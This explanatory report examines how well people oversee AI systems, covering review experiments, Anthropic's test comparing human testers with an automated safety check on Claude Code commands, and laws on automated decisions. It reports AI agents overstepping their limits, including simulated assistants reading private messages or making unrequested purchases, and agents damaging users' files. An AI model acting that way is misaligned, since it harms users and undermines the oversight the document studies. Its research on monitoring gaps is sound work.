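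The player can't overrule the AI when it has wrongly removed the best move. That is tolerable in a game, but a diagnostic system that hid the correct disease from a doctor could be dangerous. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes uses would need further safeguards, and that they tested only one toy task.

### What separates the successes from the failures

In the radiology experiment, each reader had to decide how much weight to give the AI in each case, and most got it wrong. The mammography trial and the wildfire game let participants use their judgement but made much of that decision for them. In the trial, a risk score determined how many people looked at each scan, and in the game, a tested setting determined how much choice each player had.

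The fact-checking experiment, in which people decided only the cases where the AI was unsure, fits this explanation. So does *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The researchers pooled separate answers from doctors and language models, so no doctor had to weigh the AI's opinion against their own. The mixed groups were the most accurate, which the researchers attribute to people and AI making different mistakes.

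The explanation is plausible but not well tested. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided a task between people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a substantial loss. Careful design also isn't always necessary, since the people who classified birds achieved synergy under the ordinary arrangement.

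No design can help for long if the person has nothing to add. In the radiology experiment, much of what the radiologists added came from the clinical history, which the AI lacked because privacy rules and practical difficulties make such records hard to use for training. An AI that could read those records might remove that advantage even if it read X-rays no better.

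## Whether reviewers catch the errors put before them

Even a reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't must notice an error before correcting it. People are bad at noticing things that rarely happen, and engineers knew this long before language models existed.

### Why people miss rare errors

By the early 1980s, many industrial plants ran largely by themselves while operators watched for faults. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that nobody can do this job well. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms have to detect rare faults, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm stops working.

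Psychologists have since measured the problem with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in pictures of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect despite their training, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

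When targets are rare, people in these experiments demand more evidence before they report one, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. According to a leading theory, they also give up each search sooner. They don't become much worse at telling targets from other objects, and their false alarms usually fall as their misses rise. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, their catch rate and false-correction rate will both fall as the AI improves.

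Demanding more evidence before flagging an item can be reasonable when bad items are rare. Suppose a reviewer judges each item by how suspicious it looks, and bad items look on average two standard deviations more suspicious than good ones. If half of the items are bad, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by catching 84% of the bad items and wrongly flagging 16% of the good ones. If only 1% are bad, the reviewer does so by catching about 10% of them and flagging almost no good ones. Making the fewest mistakes is the best policy if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. If a miss does 99 times as much harm and 1% of items are bad, the best policy is again to catch 84% of them.

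Reviewers may also miss errors because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. This would be a worse problem than a strict standard, because a distracted reviewer will miss severe errors as easily as trivial ones.

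### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's well-known experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, seems to show that people try less hard when their AI is better. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI, while others received recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. They knew which accuracy to expect and practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

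| Recommendations | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those whose AI was 85% accurate, and they followed its advice less often. Dell'Acqua concludes that more accurate AI can make people "fall asleep at the wheel", so an employer might get better results from a less accurate system.

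The difference in time is clear, but recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so it is more accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work harder. The difference in accuracy is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

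Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters using the 85% accurate AI would have scored about ten points higher if they had accepted all its answers. On this view, they overrode it too often. Even the recruiters whose AI was always right, and who had read that it was correct more than 99% of the time, scored only 84.8%. Collins expects the difference in time to replicate but not the difference in accuracy, and suspects that the instructions affected the results because they said one AI performed "very well" and the other "well".

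Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. The nearest comparison is *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), in which people used a model's predictions to judge whether statements were lies. They were right 57% of the time with a weak model and 76% with a strong one, but the strong model alone was right about 90% of the time. These people seem more like the radiologists who overruled good advice than the recruiters who stopped paying attention.

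### The permission-prompt study

The largest test of whether people catch an AI agent's dangerous actions was run by Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Claude Code used to prompt users to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, a second AI system (called "the automated check" in this section) blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and allows the rest. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's experiment comparing the check with people.

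Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

In Anthropic's counts, the testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

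| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. A person who saw only a few prompts might do better.

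Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance stayed the same. Such a fall would be expected from the search experiments, since people who have seen 50 harmless prompts learn that the next one is probably harmless too. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through quickly, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

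### What the approval rates show

Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Neither figure proves inattention, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. The experiment is much better evidence because the right answer there was always to refuse.

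When Claude Code instead presents a plan for a piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time. People evidently engage more with plans, which makes sense because a plan is in ordinary language, comes before the work is done, and concerns what the user wants, which the user can judge better than any model. But users often reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Testing whether they catch errors would require planting a bad step in some plans and counting how often users reject them.

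### How far to trust the result

Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and longer unattended runs make its newer models more useful. It also chose the dangerous commands, which may have been of a kind its check handles well. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude had attempted in real work. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even 30% is far below the testers' miss rate of 86%, although the two sets of actions differ.

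The testers had little to lose because the projects weren't theirs, and a programmer whose own files were at risk would probably be more careful. Anthropic tried to address this by examining real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is consistent with the test results but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would change if the safety systems flagged trivial problems more often in one mode than in the other.

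Almost all the prompts were routine, which makes the test realistic, because users mostly see routine prompts. The experiment measured how well people notice one bad command among many harmless ones. Anthropic didn't tell any group to look for danger, so the result doesn't show how well people can judge a command when they know it matters.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). In the earlier post, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who was checking every action carefully. The study supports replacing habitual clicking with an automated check, but careful review by someone who understands the system remains untested.

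### When errors are common

People also miss errors that come up often, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew Python six programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

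Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking them whether they were sure would not have exposed the problem. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the fixing. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

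Two further tasks had defects that made the tests fail, and participants readily noticed those. Seeing a failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one, so this pattern needs a larger test.

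People without programming experience did better at judging an agent's everyday actions. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those actions.

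This is more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The much higher share of bad actions may be part of the reason, and a request to read private messages is also easier to understand than a shell command. Some approvals also weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense. Of the 34 people who approved everything by hand, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted it to.

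The same people also refused 5.9% of the actions that the task required. By the break-even condition, their review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if more than about 9% of the assistant's actions are overreach. Users would probably soon abandon a real assistant that overreached that often, so the reason for asking people would have to be how severe the few bad actions are.

### Published failures

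In 2025, Deloitte delivered a report on welfare compliance to the Australian government for about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included a made-up quote from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the false references. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model and agreed to repay part of its fee.

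In May of the same year, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list on which 10 of the 15 books did not exist, though they were credited to real authors. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had produced the list with AI and admitted that he had not checked it. A syndication company had supplied the supplement containing the list, and the newspaper said its own newsroom had not reviewed it. Several organisations could have looked up the titles, and perhaps each assumed that another had done so.

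Both cases show that nominal review can fail even on errors that anyone could find with a search engine. Nobody reviewed the reading list, although a reader of the newspaper would have assumed that an editor had. That failure seems to call for somebody with the time and the duty to review, rather than the better reviewers or easier task needed when reviewers look but miss errors.

Cases like these can't show how often review fails, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports people reviewed, and errors caught before publication don't make the news. A rise in the number of cases wouldn't show that review is getting worse either, since more people could be using AI or looking for mistakes. The cases also lean towards invented books and citations, because outsiders can prove that these are false. A report with real references but a foolish recommendation is unlikely to be among them.

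Larger collections have the same limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents causing problems with people's files, and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. These counts help explain why review fails, but they don't measure the risk of switching approval off, because uneventful sessions don't produce reports.

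### Loss of skill

Someone who only reviews may lose the ability to do the work, and with it the ability to review. Bainbridge warned of this in 1983. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer have the skill to take over when it fails. The first supervisors rely on what they learned from doing the job by hand, but later generations won't have that experience. One programmer whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already felt that "my coding skills are getting rusty".

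The best-known recent evidence comes from a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out growths during colonoscopies, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

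A fall of six points is unlikely to be chance, but the AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. The patients may also have differed. Even if the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully when it was off, a habit that would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

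*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sets out what a study would need in order to separate these effects. Suppose doctors get 70% of diagnoses right before they have ever used an AI tool, 80% when they first use it, 75% after months of use, and 65% if the hospital then takes it away.

- The immediate effect is the first change, from 70% to 80%, or +10 points.
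- The habituation effect is what repeated use adds or removes, here −5 points.
- The global effect is the sum of those two, +5 points, and is what a hospital gets from adopting the tool for good.
- The skilling effect compares practised users who have lost the tool with doctors who never had it, here −5 points. A negative number means loss of skill.

A trial that switches the tool on and off from case to case can greatly overstate its benefit. Among practised users, it would compare 75% with 65% and find a benefit of ten points, twice the real one, because using the tool has made the doctors worse without it. Wang and Baiocchi propose that some doctors should always have the tool, some never, and others start or stop at staggered dates. The Polish study had no group that never had the AI, so it can't separate a loss of skill from anything else that changed at those centres. Few studies could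 do so. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it.

Bainbridge suggested that operators could keep in practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by training on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience from ordinary work. A law firm or hospital applying this idea would have people do some cases without AI even when the AI is better, and would accept somewhat worse or slower work on those cases.

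### Remedies that people have tested

#### Fewer and larger checkpoints

If people stop reading because there are too many prompts, asking less often should help, and Yan tested two ways to do so. In one, a model allowed 8 of the assistant's 18 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the user. In the other, users first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing for each whether the assistant should always do it, ask first or never do it.

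| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User writes rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Neither arrangement blocked more overreach than asking users every time, and the one with user-written rules blocked clearly less. Users who wrote rules chose "ask first" for 81% of them, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

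The experiment is inconclusive because people spent only about two minutes on their decisions, too little time to develop the fatigue that fewer prompts are supposed to prevent. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended. And having fewer prompts isn't the same as having larger checkpoints. The 39% rejection rate for plans is a reason to think that people would do better with one substantial decision than with fifty small ones, but nobody has tested this with planted errors.

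#### Planted errors and feedback

Airports and hospitals could plant rare targets to make them more common. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having them work in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

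Telling people after every item whether they were right can make them miss more targets, because it also teaches them how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the tendency to miss rare targets was stronger with such feedback or appeared only with it. Feedback that stresses misses has the opposite effect. In a mammography experiment they cite, exaggerating people's misses made them report too many cancers. An employer that misled its reviewers this way would probably lose their trust once they found out.

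Honest feedback about the errors they missed may be enough to help reviewers catch more. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out. Participants had fixed 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and fixed 51% after it. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the increase. The study also suggests that one planted error would not keep people alert for long.

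Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Employers can avoid most of this problem by planting errors in the work under review and later revealing them, since planted errors aren't evidence of how reliable the AI is. They can also measure what share of the planted errors reviewers catch, which they can't learn from an approval rate.

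#### More reviewers

Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote helps only if each reviewer catches more than half of the errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that combining several people's image labels usually reduced mistakes. But in one condition where only 10% of images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and the combined labels missed even more. If reviewers work independently and each misses 60% of errors, a majority vote of three misses 65% and a majority vote of seven misses 71%. When errors are rare and serious, one objection should be enough to stop an output, although any reviewer's false alarm will then stop one too.

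#### Workload limits

An organisation can also limit how much each person reviews. Tate and Yang describe why people want this in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*. Someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to check and rewrite it. Drafting used to take about 80% of the effort and reviewing 20%, and they say the proportions have now reversed. Some reviewers cope by letting things through. The figures come from a panel discussion with people in industry, not from measurements.

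No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned reviewers of AI output to lighter and heavier loads. The nearest evidence is from Anthropic's study, where the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected fell from about 17% at the start to about 5% later. This suggests that shorter sessions would help. But even if a limit on prompts had kept every tester as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

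## Legal duties to involve a person, and reasons other than accuracy

Some organisations must involve a person even if review doesn't improve accuracy. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its systems had automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two violations, the automated decisions and Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about them. Neither violation depends on how many of the drivers were innocent. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed.

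### What the laws count as a human decision

The Dutch authority applied Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* mentions exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

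Regulators have long rejected the idea that an organisation can avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody click "confirm". In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation and should not apply it routinely.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay and supplied the scores to lenders, who decided on the loans. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. The bureau would otherwise have fallen outside the rule, and a lender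 usually can't explain a score it didn't calculate.

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and staff "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the oversight rule, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
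- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires a person to look at each case, so a human on the loop can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though this rule has exemptions for policing and border control.

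These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one has been published. Systems already in use on the new start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 may therefore never have to comply with Article 14 if it doesn't significantly change the system's design.

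The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". An organisation can now make most significant decisions this way if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

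The Act doesn't define "meaningful", and it allows a minister to declare that particular kinds of case do or don't qualify. For the intelligence services it uses a much weaker test, under which a decision isn't automated if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The process would meet this test even if the analyst never took that opportunity, so the test requires only what Baum and Laux call a switch.

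The ICO's test for everyone else is stricter. According to its *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The ICO developed this test in a study of recruitment, where most employers thought their software only supported human decisions. In one of its examples, the software marks job candidates red, amber or green, and a manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated. Designing the scoring system doesn't count as involvement either, because people do that long before anyone applies.

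That test isn't final. The ICO published its draft guidance in March 2026, and on 13 November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Otherwise, the business generally must let people opt out or, in many cases, appeal to a human reviewer.

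| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators interpret it | To go against the recommendation | Enough to judge the recommendation | All relevant data | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | To override the output or stop the system | Training, and knowledge of the system's limits | Whatever is needed to interpret the output | December 2027 or August 2028 |
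| UK Act, under the ICO's draft test | To alter the decision before it takes effect | Enough to judge whether the result is appropriate | In the ICO's example, the application as well as the score | February 2026 |
| California's rules | To change the decision | Knowing how to interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | January 2027 |

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case. This is a serious omission, because even a trained reviewer with full authority and a complete file can't do much in 20 seconds.

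### A loan officer who confirms 99% of scores

Suppose a lender's software uses credit scores to recommend approving 800 of 1,000 loan applications a month and refusing the other 200. A loan officer can overrule it, and does so ten times.

Under the ICO's test, whether the officer is meaningfully involved depends on how they handled each application. The 99% agreement rate doesn't settle this, because a careful officer would also agree with accurate software nearly every time. The officer's working hours are some evidence. Reading 1,000 files for ten minutes each takes 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. If the officer spent only two days on them, the average was about a minute per application.

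It also matters which recommendations the officer overruled. If the officer read the files and turned ten refusals into approvals, the refused applicants probably got a real review. If all ten changes went the other way, all 200 of the software's refusals stood, and the officer may have treated those applicants like the ICO's red candidates. The lender would need records to show otherwise. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) notes that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

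Under the GDPR, the SCHUFA judgment also raises the question of whether the score itself is an automated decision. If an outside bureau produces the score and the lender refuses at least 190 of the 200 applicants with low scores, the bureau will find it hard to argue that the lender doesn't draw strongly on its scores. The lender could reply that the officer read payslips, spoke to applicants and reached the same conclusions independently. The court set no percentage, so either argument could succeed. A careful officer might therefore satisfy the UK test while the bureau's score still counted as an automated decision in the EU.

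EPIC, an American privacy group, warned the ICO that its guidance would leave a "massive loophole" if it didn't cover people who act solely on a system's conclusion. The example of the red candidates formally closes that loophole. But a refused applicant can't see how long the officer spent on the file, so enforcing the rule depends on regulators asking for the records.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

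The law already holds organisations responsible for what their systems do. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, quotes an ICO director as saying that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The lender is therefore answerable for its refusals whether or not an officer confirms them. The officer can add an explanation, which is a reason for real review but not for nominal review. Someone who has read the file can tell the applicant which debt caused the problem, while someone who only clicked "confirm" can do little more than repeat the score.

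The right to contest a decision is a better reason to involve a person. An applicant can supply facts the software never had, such as a long hospital stay that explains the missed payments. Radiologists were similarly useful because they knew the patient's history, which the AI didn't have. Appeals also take much less time than reviewing every decision. If one in ten of the 200 refused applicants appeals and each appeal takes an hour, the lender spends 20 hours a month instead of 167.

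Appeals correct only the errors that somebody notices and has the energy to fight. A person wrongly approved for a loan they can't afford is unlikely to complain. People also need to know why they were refused. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data. The case concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check.

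Another argument is that some decisions are legitimate only if a person makes them. The idea long predates current AI, and a French law of 1978 already barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. On this view, a defendant or a tenant facing eviction is owed a decision by someone who can understand what it will do to them. Error rates can't refute that moral claim, but they can be used to estimate how many more mistakes result from requiring a person to decide. The reviewer in the earlier calculation raised the error rate from 5% to 7.25%, which means about 22 more wrong decisions in every 1,000, including loans wrongly refused to people who may not share the principle.

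People also need to be able and willing to stop a system that is going wrong. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment of supposed debts. The government agreed in 2020 to refund about 470,000 of them. The fault was in the formula, so an official who checked only whether the software had applied it correctly would have found nothing wrong. Senior officials could have stopped the whole scheme, and government lawyers had questioned its legality in 2014, but it ran for years.

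People need to have kept their skills to hear appeals or take over after a shutdown. Loan officers who confirm scores all day get little practice at judging applications, so the need to keep skills doesn't justify that kind of review.

### Green's and Elish's objections

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they can do harm, because people mostly can't provide the oversight required and the promise of it makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they should have rejected. For example, if critics say that a tool for predicting reoffending is biased, its vendor can answer that a judge always makes the final decision. The critics then have to show that judges don't correct the bias, which may take years, while the court keeps using the tool.

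Reviewers in the experiments caught only a small share of errors, which supports Green's claim about what people can do. His claim about legitimacy is harder to measure, but it points to a real flaw in how organisations justify these systems. When a system is acceptable only because a reviewer corrects its errors, the organisation needs evidence that the reviewer does so. It should not cite the reviewer as the reason to trust a system that would be acceptable without one.

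Madeleine Elish objects that human reviewers take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that they protect the technology and its maker. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

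Blame is less clear-cut in a later case, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that Vasquez was looking at a phone, so there was some reason to blame the driver. But Uber had given one person a job that, according to the vigilance research Bainbridge described, nobody can do reliably for long.

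The loan officer could end up in the same position. If a regulator found that the lender was refusing people unfairly, the lender could say that the officer always had the final decision, even though an officer with two days to get through 1,000 files has very little control over the results.

### Requiring proof that oversight works

Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. This answers much of the objection about legitimacy, because an agency could no longer rely on a reviewer whose performance nobody had measured.

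*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for the AI Act, ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. The loan officer would pass most checklists because the officer has been trained and can override the system. An experiment could add 50 old applications, each with a recommendation known to be wrong, to the officer's ordinary work. If the officer corrected 30 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 46% and 72%. The lender would also need to include cases where the software was right, to see how many the officer wrongly changed. A large bank could easily afford this, but a small council might need a shared test run by a regulator.

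The AI Act doesn't clearly require such experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. This is a serious weakness in the loan example, because the lender, not the software company, sets the officer's workload. An officer who is fully aware of automation bias may still have only a minute per file.

Testing whether human review improves results is useful only if the organisation acts on a failure. A lender that finds its loan officer makes results worse could give the officer better training or more time, then test again. If that didn't help, UK law would usually let the lender automate the decisions and spend the money saved on appeals. The EU's GDPR would allow this only under an exception, such as necessity for a contract, so the lender might have to keep the officer even if its tests showed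 that the officer made results worse.

### At each decision, or over the whole system

Accountability for ordinary loans probably requires someone who controls the system and a competent reviewer for anyone who contests a result, but not a person at each decision. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly lets online platforms remove posts automatically but doesn't let them decide users' complaints solely by automated means. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office and a law firm, says human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". A lender can meet that standard more easily for 20 appeals than for 1,000 applications.

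The case for having a person review each decision is much stronger when an appeal would come too late, as with an arrest, a deportation or a missile strike. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches makes sense for this reason. A person may also be necessary when those affected are unlikely to learn of the decision, since they can't appeal it. Even then, the reviewer needs enough time and information to reach a different answer from the system's.

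Making someone accountable for the whole system also partly answers Elish's objection, provided the lender names the right person. That should be whoever chooses the software, sets the score needed for approval and decides how many files each officer gets, because that person controls most of what goes wrong. But a manager who sees a 2% error rate can't tell which 20 of 1,000 applicants were treated wrongly, so an appeal still has to reach somebody who will open the file.

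## Ways to measure the human share of a decision

The loan officer in the earlier example signs all 1,000 decisions but changes only ten of the software's recommendations. The human share is 100% if we count signatures and 1% if we count changes. Both figures are correct, so anyone who publishes a human share has to state the unit. Every unit in use leaves out something important.

### Decisions, words, minutes and interventions

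One method is to list the decisions behind a piece of work and credit each one to the person or the AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) does this for coding sessions and reports that people make most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it.

The measured human share depends heavily on what counts as a decision. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reuses a list of the choices that many teams of social scientists made when analysing the same question. The full list has 193 entries, but the original study's text mentions 166 decisions, and its statistics use only the 107 that at least three teams made. Most of the entries left out of the statistics are choices that only one or two teams made, and the rest are mainly labels such as team numbers. If people had made 100 of the 107 decisions and an AI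 were credited with everything else, the human share would be 93% of the 107, 60% of the 166 or 52% of the 193.

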